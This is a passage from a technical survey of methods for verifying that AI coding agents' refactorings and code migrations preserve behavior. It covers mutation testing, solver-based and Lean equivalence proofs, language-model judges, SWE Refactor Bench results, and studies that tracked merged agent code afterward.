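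Often, it's enough to show that a mutant is not equivalent to the original, which takes only one allowed input on which the two behave differently. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models wrote mutants that had to pass a problem's basic tests and fail a much larger hidden suite. Any mutant that did both contained a real fault that the basic tests had missed. A refactoring task has no hidden suite, but a differential test against the original can take its place. If neither the tests nor the differential test can distinguish a mutant from the original, its equivalence remains uncertain, and a scoring program can leave it out.

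Equivalent mutants are also useful for finding tests that are too strict, because each one is a small edit that preserves behavior, and a test should accept it. Yu and colleagues used such mutants to find and loosen tests that were tied to one solution. They decided which mutants were equivalent by a majority vote of three language models, so some labels may be wrong.

### Computing cost

The basic method runs the tests once for every mutant. With 200 mutants and a test suite that takes 15 minutes, the limit in CodeTaste, one task takes 50 hours of computing. Google runs 500 million tests a day and considers the full method infeasible at that scale. Its system mutates only changed lines that the tests cover, makes one mutant per line and skips code such as logging statements.

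In training, every attempt at a task starts from the same original code, so the builder can calculate once, before training starts, which mutants the existing tests kill, and reuse the results for thousands of attempts. Tests generated for each patch would need a new calculation every time. Either way, a tool can stop testing a mutant as soon as one test fails, and skip tests that never reach the mutated line.

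### Planted faults and the mistakes agents make

Mutants are usually small changes to a single operator or statement, while an agent may misunderstand how several functions work together. Mohsin and colleagues measured this gap in bug fixing. They trained an agent to write both a fix and a test, using a reward that depended partly on how many faulty versions of the fix the test detected. They then gave the agent's tests four types of faulty code:

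| Source of the faulty code | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Kinds of mutant used in training | 91% |
| Kinds of mutant left out of training | 84% |
| A separate mutant generator left out of training | 79% |
| Wrong fixes that other models had produced | 74% |

Judging these tests by the familiar mutants would overestimate their ability to catch natural mistakes by 17 percentage points. Part of this gap probably comes from training on those mutants, so it may be smaller for tests that developers wrote without seeing any mutants. Training on the mutants was still useful: the agent fixed 43.0 percent of the issues on its first attempt, compared with 38.1 percent when it trained without them.

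Mutants can also be made to resemble refactoring mistakes more closely. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026) created mutants by changing one operation in each correct refactoring, such as the index passed to an iterator or the action taken when a queue is full. It confirmed that the mutants were faulty using tests that passed on both the original code and the correct refactoring. The builder of a training environment could make similar mutants from mistakes in earlier agents' failed attempts, such as replacing a check for `None` with `or`.

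## Equivalence checking: proofs, partial proofs and model judgments

Tests that kill every mutant still try only a finite number of inputs. Equivalence checking tries to prove that two versions of a program agree on every allowed input, or to find an input on which they differ.

A proof covers inputs that nobody thought to test, and some researchers argue that only a proof establishes that a change preserved behavior. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, make this case for agents that rewrite code to run faster, which, like refactoring, must preserve its behavior. They cite Edsger Dijkstra's observation that testing can show the presence of errors but not their absence, and an audit of one test-based optimization system that found correctness failures in 39.5 percent of the GPU programs it had accepted.

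### Why no checker works for every program

Equivalence is undecidable, which means that no procedure gives a correct answer for every pair of programs. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually finishes. Given any program P that needs no input, we can write one function that returns 0 and another that runs P, discards whatever it produces, and then returns 0. The two functions behave the same exactly when P finishes, so a checker that could always determine equivalence could also determine whether any given program finishes.

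Strichman's talk *Regression Verification* sets out six notions of equivalence. *Regression Verification for unbalanced recursive functions* (Strichman and Veitsman, 2016) focuses on a looser definition called partial equivalence, which requires equal outputs on equal inputs only when both versions finish. This is undecidable too. If the second function above returns 1 instead of 0, the two are partially equivalent only if P never finishes. A function that loops forever is also partially equivalent to every other function. This loophole matters for training, so the check needs a time limit or a separate proof that the new code finishes.

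Program equivalence is undecidable in general, but a checker can still prove that some refactorings preserve behavior. Practical checkers restrict the problem and may return "unknown". Some accept only a limited language. *Automatic Equivalence Checking of UF+IA Programs* (Lopes and Monteiro, 2013) handles programs built from integer arithmetic and calls to functions whose bodies the checker ignores. Others examine only a fixed number of iterations of each loop, or check one function or one transformation at a time.

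### Asking a solver for a counterexample

One common method combines both versions into a single program, called a product program, that runs them on the same input and compares the results:

```python
def product(code, table, default):
    before = original(code, table, default)
    after = refactored(code, table, default)
    assert before == after
```

The two versions are equivalent if no allowed input makes the assertion fail. To check this, a tool can translate the code into formulas and pass them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions.

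For `discount`, suppose that the stored values and the default are all whole numbers. The following script uses Z3, a widely used solver:

```python
from z3 import Bool, Ints, If, And, Implies, solve

listed = Bool("listed")      # is the code in the table?
value, default = Ints("value default")

original = If(listed, value, default)
refactored = If(And(listed, value != 0), value, default)

solve(original != refactored)
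solve(original != refactored, Implies(listed, value != 0))
```

The first call to `solve` looks for values that make the outputs differ. They differ only when a listed code has the value 0 and the default is not 0, so the solver returns such a case, for example with a default of 1. The second call adds the precondition that a listed code never has the value 0. It reports no solution, which proves that the two formulas agree on every remaining input.

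The solver works from the condition `value != 0` instead of trying one value after another, so the range of possible values makes no difference, unlike in random testing. The integers in this script have no upper or lower limit.

Symbolic execution reaches the same answer by a different route. It runs a function with symbols in place of actual values, and records the condition and the result for each path through the code. Differential symbolic execution does this for both versions and compares the results wherever their conditions overlap:

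| Original's path | Refactored version's path | Inputs that follow both | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the default | Returns the default | Missing code | Same |
| Returns the default | Returns the value | None | |
| Returns the value | Returns the value | Listed code, value not 0 | Same |
| Returns the value | Returns the default | Listed code, value 0 | 0 and the default |

The last row is the combination that coverage guidance can miss. The table also shows that the two versions are equivalent on whole numbers exactly when either no listed code has the value 0 or the default is 0.

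A solver can't determine which precondition holds in the shop. If someone writing a training task assumes that values are never 0, but the shop's database accepts 0, customers get the wrong discount even though the proof is valid.

The formulas also simplify the Python code, since the proof covers only tables of whole numbers. A real table can hold any kind of object, and `or` runs the object's own truth test. If the object is an array from the numerical library NumPy with more than one element, that test raises an error, so the refactored function would crash where the original returned the array. Larger functions are also harder to check because the number of paths can double with each branch. Twenty independent branches give about a million paths, and a loop may have no fixed limit on its number of iterations.

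### Proving a kind of refactoring once

The refactoring tools in code editors also use preconditions, but on the program rather than on its inputs. In this approach, which Opdyke developed in the early 1990s, each kind of refactoring has a list of conditions, and if the program meets them, the change should preserve behavior. For example, Gheyi and colleagues note that a tool that moves code into a new class must first check that no existing class has the same name. The difficult reasoning happens once for each kind of refactoring, and the tool then only has to check the conditions.

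The guarantee fails if the list is incomplete. In *Bugs in the Shadows*, Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested Rope, a refactoring library for Python. Rope allowed them to rename the method `__lt__` to `compare`. Python calls `__lt__` whenever a program compares two objects with `<`, so the comparison crashed after the rename. Rope also performed 316 of 317 renames to Python keywords, which are reserved words such as `if`, and a type checker found new errors after every one.

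Gheyi and colleagues explain that complete lists of preconditions are hard to write because language features interact in many ways. Coding agents also usually edit the text directly, so a proof about renaming applies to an agent's patch only if the patch is exactly a rename. An agent could call a refactoring tool instead, but the result would then depend on the tool's preconditions.

### Comparing one function at a time

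Proving that a program is correct normally requires a formal specification of what it should do. In *Regression Verification*, Strichman and Godlin considered it unrealistic to expect programmers to write such specifications for large programs, because describing what code should do is often as hard as writing it. Their alternative, regression verification, uses the previous version of the program as the specification.

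Godlin and Strichman, in *Regression verification*, give two further reasons why proving two versions equivalent can be easier than ordinary verification. The problem divides naturally into smaller ones, and the similarity between the versions usually supplies the fact needed to prove that their loops and recursive functions agree. In a talk published by Microsoft, Strichman described an algorithm that pairs up the functions in the two versions and tries to prove each pair equivalent. Once it has proved a pair equivalent, it doesn't need to examine their code again. It replaces calls to either function with calls to the same unknown function, and assumes only that equal arguments give equal results.

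This also works for functions that call themselves:

```python
def total_old(n):
    if n <= 0:
        return 0
    return n + total_old(n - 1)

def total_new(n):
    if n < 1:
        return 0
    return total_new(n - 1) + n
```

The checker replaces both inner calls with the same unknown function, U. For a positive whole number n, the old version returns n + U(n − 1) and the new one returns U(n − 1) + n, which are equal. For any other whole number, both return 0. If the inner calls agree, the outer calls agree too, so the functions are partially equivalent. But if an agent replaces the recursion with the formula n(n + 1)/2 for positive numbers, the new version has no inner call to match, and somebody has to supply a different proof.

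Treating functions as unknown can also cause false alarms. Suppose the old code calls `max(a, b)` and the new code calls `max(b, a)`, which gives the same result for ordinary numbers. A checker that treats `max` as an unknown function has to allow for different results, so it reports a difference that can't occur. Running both versions on the reported input would expose the mistake.

*SymDiff* (Lahiri, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2012) checks whether programs are equivalent and displays differences in their behavior. It works on Boogie, an intermediate language designed for verification, so it can handle any language that has a translator to Boogie. The paper lists C, C# and x86 machine code as examples.

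Many refactorings move work between functions, which makes it harder to pair old functions with new ones. An agent might move the check for a missing code from `discount` into the functions that call it. The new `discount` is then not equivalent to the old one, even if the whole program behaves the same. *Mutual Summaries*, by Hawblitzel, Kawaguchi and colleagues, presents a method for changes that span several functions. It replaces strict equality with a contract that describes how two functions relate. A person or tool still has to find the right contracts, which the method then checks one pair at a time.

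According to Strichman and Veitsman, the effort required for regression verification depends on how much the two programs differ in meaning, not on their size. The method is therefore better suited to small patches in large repositories than to large refactorings like those in CodeTaste.

A proof can also cover only part of a program's behavior. *Understanding Large-scale Codebase Refactoring through Semantic-aware Differencing* describes a tool for a company that rewrites machine-generated COBOL, an old business language, into more readable COBOL. The tool compares the order of conditions, jumps and database queries in the two versions and ignores most other statements. If it can't match part of the program, it marks that part for manual review. Ignoring the other statements is reasonable here because only 17 of the company's 140 rewriting rules affect them directly, and those rules make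 simple changes. An AI agent doesn't follow a list of rules like this, so it could change an addition to a subtraction in a price calculation, and the comparison would find no difference.

### A formal checker as a training reward

A compiler turns source code into machine code in many steps, any of which can introduce an error. Translation validation checks that the code behaves the same before and after a step, instead of proving in advance that the compiler is always right. The same approach suits coding agents, because nobody can prove that an agent will always write correct patches.

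Alive2 is a translation validator for LLVM, a widely used compiler system. It checks code in LLVM's intermediate representation, a low-level language between source code and machine code. It unrolls each loop a limited number of times, so it can miss a difference that appears only in later iterations.

Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VeriOpt*, used Alive2 as part of the reward for training a language model with 3 billion parameters. The model received one function at a time in unoptimized form and had to write a faster version. For the early stages of training, the reward was:

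r = t(1 + a(1 + m)) + b

Here t is 1 if the answer has the required format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves it equivalent to the input, and m is 1 if it exactly matches the compiler's own optimized version. The last term, b, measures textual similarity to that version on a scale from 0 to 1. A correctly formatted answer scores at least 2 if Alive2 proves it equivalent, and 4 if it is an exact match. Without a proof it scores less than 2, because only an exact match has a similarity of 1, and Alive2 had already proved the compiler's version equivalent. An unproved answer can therefore earn partial credit for resembling the compiler's version, but it always scores less than a correctly formatted answer with a proof.

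Equivalence alone would be a poor reward because a copy of the input is always equivalent. Before training, 73.2 percent of the model's answers passed Alive2, but most of these were copies. In the last stage of training, an answer earned a reward only if Alive2 proved it equivalent to the input and its estimated running time was shorter than the input's. The running-time requirement rules out copies, as a structure check does in refactoring.

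| Result on 4,386 test functions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent, code changed | 720 (16.4%) | 3,873 (88.3%) |
| Proved equivalent, copy of the input | 2,490 (56.8%) | 67 (1.5%) |
| Not equivalent | 185 (4.2%) | 237 (5.4%) |
| Invalid code | 927 (21.1%) | 132 (3.0%) |
| No conclusion | 64 (1.5%) | 66 (1.5%) |

After training, the model gave slightly more wrong answers, but it also attempted far more changes. Among valid answers that changed the code, the share that were not equivalent fell from about 19 to 6 percent. The optimized functions ran an estimated 2.3 times as fast as the unoptimized ones, close to the 2.39 times for the hand-written part of LLVM that does the same job.

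Reinforcement learning alone, applied directly to the original model, raised the number of useful changes, but only 50.1 percent of the model's answers passed Alive2. Fang and colleagues then collected the model's failed attempts, paired them with Alive2's error messages and the compiler's correct versions, and trained the model to imitate the corrections before continuing with reinforcement learning.

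Inconclusive results were rare partly because of how the researchers chose the functions. They kept only those for which Alive2 could prove the compiler's own optimization correct, and removed any that caused a timeout or were longer than 2,048 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). The optimizations were also mostly local changes that rarely touched loops. Even so, the researchers found a couple of test cases where Alive2 gave the wrong answer, probably because of loops.

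Alive2 succeeds less often on harder transformations. Ye and colleagues report that it accepted only 38.2 percent of the test programs in LLM-Vectorizer, a system that rewrites loops to process several values at once. *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) calls the coverage of such verification "limited and unreliable". If a training reward counts an inconclusive result as a failure, it penalizes correct changes that are hard to prove and encourages the model to make simpler ones.

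*SuperCoder* (2025) trained a model on a similar task, using tests instead of a formal checker. The reward is zero if the new code fails to compile or fails any test, and otherwise equals the speedup. Fang and colleagues cite a 96 percent correctness rate for that model. That rate isn't directly comparable with their own figure of about 90 percent, because a program can pass all the tests without being equivalent to the original.

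### Proofs written by the agent

An agent can also write the proof itself. Ye and colleagues had agents work in Lean, a programming language that can also express proofs about its programs. Given a function f, the agent had to write a faster version f′ and prove that f(x) = f′(x) for every valid x. Lean's proof-checking kernel then verified the proof in a fresh copy of the repository, so the agent could not alter the original function or add assumptions that made the proof easier.

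With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents produced faster versions and proofs of equivalence for 156 of 189 short functions. One function found the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The original tried both taking and skipping each number, which could require 2ⁿ branches for a list of n numbers. The agent's version built a table of intermediate answers and ran more than 4,000 times as fast. To prove the two equivalent, the agent had to show how each table lookup corresponded to a call in the original recursion, which a method that only matches up similar calls could not have done.

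The 156 successes don't show how often an agent could prove a refactoring correct if somebody else had specified it. These agents could drop an idea that was hard to prove and try another, but a refactoring task usually specifies the new structure, which leaves the agent less freedom to choose a change that is easy to prove. The remaining 33 functions aren't necessarily all failed proofs, because they include any that the agents couldn't make faster.

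Few large applications exist in Lean, so Ye and colleagues first had agents translate programs from C, C++, Go and Rust. Agents then wrote 92 faster functions, with proofs, in 17 of the 40 translated programs. But the proofs compare one Lean version with another, and only tests connect the Lean code to the original program. Across all 40 translations, the Lean programs passed 87.7 percent of the hidden tests that the originals had passed. Most of the optimized programs were still several times slower than the originals.

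The agents could choose only functions that did not read files, use the network or have other outside effects, because Lean does not define how those operations behave. Ye and colleagues suggest modeling a program that has these effects as a function that takes the responses it receives and returns the requests it makes. Someone would still have to write this model and make sure it matches the real system.

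They also describe a guarded version for cases where the new code is correct only under some precondition. It runs the new code when the precondition holds and the original code otherwise, so it is equivalent to the original on every input. This makes sense for optimization, but it would defeat the purpose of simplifying `discount`, since the old code would have to stay.

### Language models as judges

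A language model can give an opinion on whether almost any patch preserves behavior, without a translator, a specification or a proof. Gheyi and colleagues tested this on 226 faulty refactorings of Java programs that averaged 10.8 lines. In 185 cases the refactored program didn't compile, and in the other 41 it compiled but behaved differently. The model got credit for one of these 41 only if it wrote a test that ran on both versions and gave different outcomes.

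| Model, first attempt | All 226 faults | The 41 behavior changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.5% | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 38 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 94.7% | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 40 |

The overall percentages are less useful for checking agents' work than the results on the 41 behavior changes, because a compiler can settle the other cases. On one of those other cases, GPT-5.4 wrongly answered in all five attempts that the program compiled. The results may also be too favorable, since the bug reports were public and may have been in the models' training data. They also depended on the settings. GPT-5.4 detected only 24 of the 41 behavior changes when the researchers set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

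Every refactoring in this set was faulty, so the set measures only how many faults the models missed. To measure false alarms, the researchers used 50 small refactorings that had passed compilation and SafeRefactor's tests. GPT-OSS-20B wrongly rejected seven and GPT-5.4 two, though GPT-5.4 ran with more reasoning than in the main experiment.

Larger programs were harder to judge. Gheyi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the changed lines and a little surrounding code from 44 refactorings in real Java projects. It answered "unknown" for 18 of them, mainly because the answer depended on code it wasn't given. It judged another 24 to preserve behavior, but nobody independently verified those judgments.

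Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026), in *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, studied 217 refactorings that Rope had made in TextBlob, a Python library for processing text. A developer with ten years of experience read only the changed lines and judged that 64 refactorings changed behavior. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B the same lines three times and took its most frequent answer. The model's recall was 91 percent and its precision 67 percent.

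These rates correspond to about 58 changes detected, 6 missed and 29 false alarms. By the expert's standard, accepting only the refactorings that the model approved would have reduced the share of broken refactorings from 29 to about 5 percent. It would also have rejected about 19 percent of the correct ones. The model gave the same answer all three times in only 77.9 percent of cases.

The expert's judgments are uncertain. In one refactoring, Rope deleted a public method called `upper`. The model flagged that other programs might call it, but the expert saw no such call in the changed lines and judged that behavior was preserved. The study counts this as a false alarm, although the deletion would break any program that called `upper`.

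This problem was much larger with GPT-5.2 Thinking, which flagged all 64 refactorings that the expert considered faulty, but also 133 of the 153 that the expert considered correct. Many of its warnings depended on code outside the patch. One warning, about a refactoring that moved part of a method into a new one, was that a subclass could override the new method and change the output. Python allows this, but Oliveira and colleagues did not establish that any such subclass existed. A reward based on these verdicts would reject most of the refactorings that the expert accepted.

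A claim that two versions differ is much stronger evidence when it includes an input anyone can run. If a model gives a listed code worth 0 and a default of 5, a script can call both versions of `discount` and confirm that they return 0 and 5. If the model only explains that `or` might change the result, someone has to check whether the explanation is right and whether the problem can occur. Running the code also catches mistakes in the model's evidence. Across five attempts at the 41 behavior changes, GPT-5.4 wrote five tests that did not compile and one that failed to show a difference.

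A runnable test still has to use only permitted inputs and observations. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged two correct refactorings. Both times, its test used reflection, a Java feature that lets a program inspect its own structure, to reach a field that ordinary callers were not meant to use.

No single run of the code can confirm a language model's verdict that two versions are equivalent. A solver or Lean can support that verdict with a proof, which holds within the limits of the tool's model of the programming language and under the stated preconditions, but a language model's approval alone provides no proof. Ye and colleagues cite a system that paired a bounded formal checker with a language-model judge and still had a false-acceptance rate of 33.8 percent.

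## Can the checks be fixed in advance?

Solvers and proof systems can handle few repositories, so most checks on a refactoring run the code on a finite number of inputs. Somebody can choose those inputs before the agent starts work or after it submits. Checks recorded in advance take little compute to rerun and are the same for every attempt. Searching the finished code can find faults that nobody anticipated, but it takes more compute and may give different results each time.

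The best evidence on this choice comes from *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026), which uses both methods. It ran every attempt through a large fixed suite, then had six agents search for faults in the attempts that passed. The tasks are whole-repository migrations, which are similar to ordinary refactoring but harder. An agent has to move a working program to another programming language, framework, platform or build system without changing its observable behavior.

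### How SWE Refactor Bench works

Each of the 20 tasks starts from a real open-source project, such as the database SQLite or the compression library zlib. Seven tasks change the language, seven the framework, three the platform and three the build system. The agent gets the original code, the tools for both the old and new versions, and 6 to 30 hours, but no internet access.

Scoring has three stages. The first, a migration audit, checks the code's structure. A language model reads the old and new code and answers questions such as whether the build still compiles any C. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer counts. An attempt that fails any question scores zero. Two outside researchers independently judged 156 attempts and agreed with the audit on 140. In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the audit was stricter.

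The second stage consists of 130,118 characterization tests of the original programs, covering behavior such as printed output, exit codes, web responses and installed files. The agent never sees these tests, and its code must pass every one for its task. The builders first check the original program against its own recorded behavior and reject the task if anything fails.

In the third stage, six coding agents called verifiers get both versions of the code and one hour each. Five each search an assigned area, such as a server's routes, and the sixth can search anywhere. A verifier can reject an attempt only by submitting a test that passes on the original and fails on the new code, with the same result in three repeats.

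Even this search needs some rules in advance. For cmark, a library that processes Markdown text, Hong and colleagues list 15 areas that verifiers may test and 11 that they may not. The forbidden areas include the internal layout of data and anything the original also gets wrong. Verifiers also may not write a test that detects which version it is running on, because it could pass on one and fail on the other even if both behave the same.

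The score for an attempt is:

a × c × (0.4 + 0.6 × s/6)

Here a is 1 if the attempt passes the audit, c is 1 if it passes every fixed check, and s is the number of verifiers that find no counterexample. The score is 0 if either a or c is 0. Otherwise the attempt gets 0.4, plus 0.1 for each verifier that finds no counterexample.

Hong and colleagues chose a gradual scale because six failed searches are stronger evidence than one, though not proof of equivalence. That makes sense when no verifier finds a counterexample, but a single valid one proves that the behavior changed. An attempt that two verifiers break still scores 0.8, while one that fails a single fixed check scores 0. The number of accepted attempts, those that none of the six verifiers breaks, is therefore easier to interpret than the average score.

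### Where the 520 attempts stopped

The researchers tested eight models at various levels of reasoning effort, 26 configurations in all. Each configuration attempted each task once, for a total of 520 attempts.

Of these, 118 passed every fixed check, but 30 of the 118 failed the audit. The audit was necessary because untouched code passes any test of preserved behavior. Five of the 30 did rewrite cmark in Rust, but failed because they copied the structure of the C code statement by statement, including its manual memory management.

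The other 88 went to the verifiers, which broke 60 and left 28 accepted.

| Kind of migration | Attempts | Passed the audit | Also passed every fixed check | Also survived all six verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build system | 78 | 63 | 34 | 6 |
| Platform | 78 | 45 | 17 | 4 |
| Framework | 182 | 132 | 25 | 14 |
| Language | 182 | 100 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 520 | 340 | 88 | 28 |

The median time to find a counterexample was 17 minutes. Verifiers that found none searched for a median of 32.8 minutes, so most of them stopped well before their hour was up.

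The fixed checks still caught most of the known faults. Of the 340 attempts that passed the audit, 252 failed a fixed check and the verifiers broke another 60, so the fixed checks caught 81 percent of the 312 attempts known to be faulty. The verifiers didn't examine the 252, so we can't tell how many of them a search alone would have caught.

Some faults were small enough that a shorter suite could easily have missed them. Eighteen attempts failed exactly one check. In a task that moved a website from the Vue framework to React, four models failed the same check out of 21,769. The original home page's address ended in `/#/`, and the new one ended in `/`. According to Hong and colleagues, this would break every bookmark and shared link to the site.

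The fixed checks missed 19 percent of the known faulty migrations, close to the 21.65 percent that ordinary tests missed in Dristi and Dwyer's study of small Python programs. Yet 68 percent of the migrations that passed the fixed checks were broken, compared with about 7 percent of the Python refactorings that passed their tests. The difference arises because the agents changed behavior in at least 92 percent of the completed migrations, while the models in the Python study did so in 26 percent of their refactorings. With that lower error rate, a suite that missed 19 percent of faults would leave only about 6 percent of the passing work broken, so the 68 percent figure is a poor guide to how often ordinary refactorings that pass fixed checks are broken.

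The fixed checks also worked much better on some tasks than others. By these checks alone, agents did best at changing build systems, completing 34 of 78 attempts, but the verifiers broke 28 of those 34. In one task, moving the Java library Gson from one build tool to another, 13 attempts passed the audit and all 2,669 fixed checks, but the verifiers broke all 13. Hong and colleagues point out that these migrations leave most of the program's own code unchanged, which may explain why so many pass the fixed checks.

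### What the recorded checks missed

One counterexample came from ChartMuseum, a server that stores software packages. The task was to replace Gin, the framework that handled its web requests, with another called chi. ChartMuseum accepts uploads in two forms, and it decides which handler to use by reading the request's `Content-Type` header. The original takes the text up to the first space or semicolon, while the new version takes the text up to the first semicolon. These rules agree on a header like this:

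`multipart/form-data; boundary=x`

But if a client puts a space before the semicolon, the new version keeps that space as part of the format's name and sends the request to the wrong handler. The person who wrote the fixed checks did not know that Gin worked this way.

Another came from translating go-yaml, a library that reads the configuration file format YAML, from Go to the language Zig. The original uses Go's standard date parser, which accepts a comma as well as a period before fractions of a second, so it reads `2001-12-14T21:59:43,10Z` as a time. The Zig version reads the same text as a string, so a program that expects a time gets the wrong type of value.

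In a third case, a version of SQLite migrated to a new platform left behind a temporary file. The original deletes two such files when a database switches from one logging mode to another, but the new version deletes only one.

Hong and colleagues argue that nobody can write checks like these in advance. This seems too strong, at least for the comma, because a generator that varied the punctuation in dates could have recorded the original code's output before any agent started. But a large program depends on thousands of such rules, and its author can't explore them all. A verifier can concentrate on the places where the new code does something differently.

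All three cases involve rules from a framework, a standard library or a platform. An ordinary refactoring usually keeps these in place, so the agent has fewer hidden rules to reproduce. The agent can still make the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale, as with the `or` in `discount`.

A benchmark builder can also run the search first and keep the results, as Yu and colleagues did when they added tests to reject a model's faulty solutions. Everyone who uses the benchmark then runs the same stronger test suite. But the faulty solutions are guesses about what future agents will get wrong, so an agent that makes a new kind of mistake can still pass.

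### The result depends on who searches

All six verifiers examined the same 88 attempts. The two that ran on Claude Opus 5 broke 55.7 and 53.4 percent of them, while the other four, which ran on weaker models, broke between 21.6 and 26.1 percent.

The assigned search areas probably don't explain this gap. One of the two Opus verifiers had an assigned area and the other could search anywhere, yet their rates were only 2.3 percentage points apart. The choice of model seems to have mattered much more than the instructions.

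Without the two strongest verifiers, the benchmark would have accepted 46 attempts instead of 28, even though the migrated code would have been the same. A stronger verifier might reject some of those 28 as well.

The two strongest verifiers accounted for most of the difference in the final count, but the weaker ones caught faults that those two missed. Of the 11 attempts that only one verifier broke, four were broken by a weaker one.

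Claude Opus 5 also had the highest score of the models attempting the migrations. Its verifiers broke 40.8 percent of the Opus attempts and 65.0 percent of the others. The four other verifiers showed a similar pattern, breaking 17.1 percent of the Opus attempts and 29.1 percent of the rest. The simplest explanation is that the Opus attempts had fewer faults, or faults that were harder to find, rather than a bias in the Opus verifiers toward Opus's own attempts.

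Because scores depend on the verifiers, they are hard to compare over time. If one company tests its agent this year and another tests a different agent next year with better verifiers, the second agent could do better work and still get a lower score. Hong and colleagues expect their 20 tasks to be scored more strictly as models improve.

Keeping the same verifiers would help, but only while their models remain available, and a second search by the same model may find different faults. A better solution is to save every submission and run new verifiers on the old submissions too. This puts all the agents on the same scale again, but it requires repeating the searches.

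### The case for fixed checks

A fixed suite can be convenient because new models can be ranked without retesting earlier ones. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), for example, tests models on rewriting 40 programs in other languages and grades most of the results with 100 to 400 hidden tests per program. By late October, it had scored 79 models on the same scale.

The ranking also shows that models have improved quickly since Hong and colleagues published their results in August 2026. Claude Opus 5, the best model in their comparison, passed 57.5 percent of the tests in Code Migration, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 69.8 percent, Gemini 4 Argon 68.2 percent and GPT-6 Astra 67.7 percent. Models like these would probably complete more of the migrations in SWE Refactor Bench, but they would probably also be better verifiers, so the share of accepted attempts could go up or down.

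However, a shared set of tests can rank agents in the wrong order if the tests are weak. After Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the first-place agent fell to fifth. Some agents had benefited more than others from gaps in the original tests.

Fixed suites can also change over time. Vals AI replaced the first version of Code Migration with one that uses revised tests and different software for running the agents, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. But such a change has a known date and affects every model in the new version, whereas a search after submission can vary with every attempt.

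The other advantage of recorded checks is that replaying them takes little more than computing time, while six verifiers can use up to six hours of agent time on a single attempt. The difference matters even more in training, where a model makes many attempts at each task.

The two methods work well in sequence. Because SWE Refactor Bench starts with the stages that use fewer resources, only 88 of the 520 attempts needed verifiers, which reduced the number of searches from 3,120 to 528. The benchmark's builders could also add each valid counterexample to the fixed suite. The ChartMuseum test, for example, would apply to any later attempt at the same task. The suite would catch faults that verifiers had already found, so the verifiers could look for new ones.

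### What happens after the code is accepted

A search may find more differences than a fixed suite, but the extra differences may not cause trouble for users. One way to find out is to track accepted code and see what people later have to fix.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one such case. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and Sumner, its creator, works at Anthropic. Over 11 days, up to 64 copies of an Anthropic model at a time translated Bun from Zig to Rust, adding about a million lines of code. Sumner merged the new version after it passed the entire test suite on every platform, with more than a million checks on each. At least two other copies of the model had also reviewed each change, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong.

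Less than two months later, the team knew of 19 regressions from the rewrite. One involved text stored as pairs of bytes. If the data had an odd number of bytes, the old version ignored the last one, but the new version crashed. A differential test that tried data of different lengths might well have found this before the merge.

Nineteen regressions is a small number for a rewrite of this size, and the team has fixed them all, but the count includes only those that somebody noticed. The team now also runs random inputs through Bun's parsers continuously, which has led to about 15 more fixes. Some of those bugs may have existed in the old version too.

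Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 merged pull requests by coding agents, drawn from many projects, for 30 days each. For 22.9 percent of them, they found a later bug fix that changed at least one of the same files. The figure fell to 4.5 percent when they used a language model to check whether the later change fixed a problem that the pull request had introduced. Counting every later fix to the same files would therefore have overestimated the failures by a factor of about five.

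They also compared agents with people working in the same repositories over the same period. The odds of a pull request needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). About half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 repositories for about a year and classified the purpose of each later change or removal. Overall, agents' code needed about as much maintenance as people's code, but its rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, was 46 percent higher. This method can follow code for longer than 30 days, but it is less precise about causes because a bug fix may also change correct lines.

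Neither study focuses on refactoring or compares ways of checking it. To compare them, researchers could collect refactorings that passed a fixed suite and were merged a year or more ago. They could then have verifiers search each one for counterexamples, without showing them the project's later history. If the refactorings with counterexamples needed more fixes after merging than the others, that would be good evidence that the search finds faults that matter.

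The study would have to be fairly large, because most merged code never gets a verified fix. Suppose 3 percent of the refactorings without a counterexample needed a fix within 30 days, compared with 6 percent of those with one. The researchers would need about 750 refactorings in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. They would also need verifiers trained before the fixes became public, since a newer model might flag a bug only because the fix was in its training data.

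If the two groups needed fixes equally often, the result would be harder to interpret, because the extra counterexamples might be differences that users never encounter or that they encounter but don't report.

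## Which differences count as a change in behavior

The more a check compares, the more harmless differences it finds. For example, a classifier judged few of the extra differences DiffTestGen found to be unintended. Suppose a single mismatch fails an attempt, and a correct refactoring goes through 100 independent comparisons, each with a 1 percent chance of an incidental difference, such as a reordered list. The check will reject the refactoring about 63 percent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

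Somebody therefore has to decide which differences matter. On the strict view, any difference a caller could detect is a change in behavior, while on the contract view, only differences in documented or intended behavior count.

### The case for each view

The main argument for the strict view is that callers come to depend on behavior nobody promised them. Programmers call this Hyrum's Law, after the engineer Hyrum Wright. A book by engineers at Google states that with enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". Their example is the order in which a hash table, a common structure for storing data, returns its items. Most programmers know not to rely on this order, but some code uses it as a source of random numbers and would break if the order became predictable.

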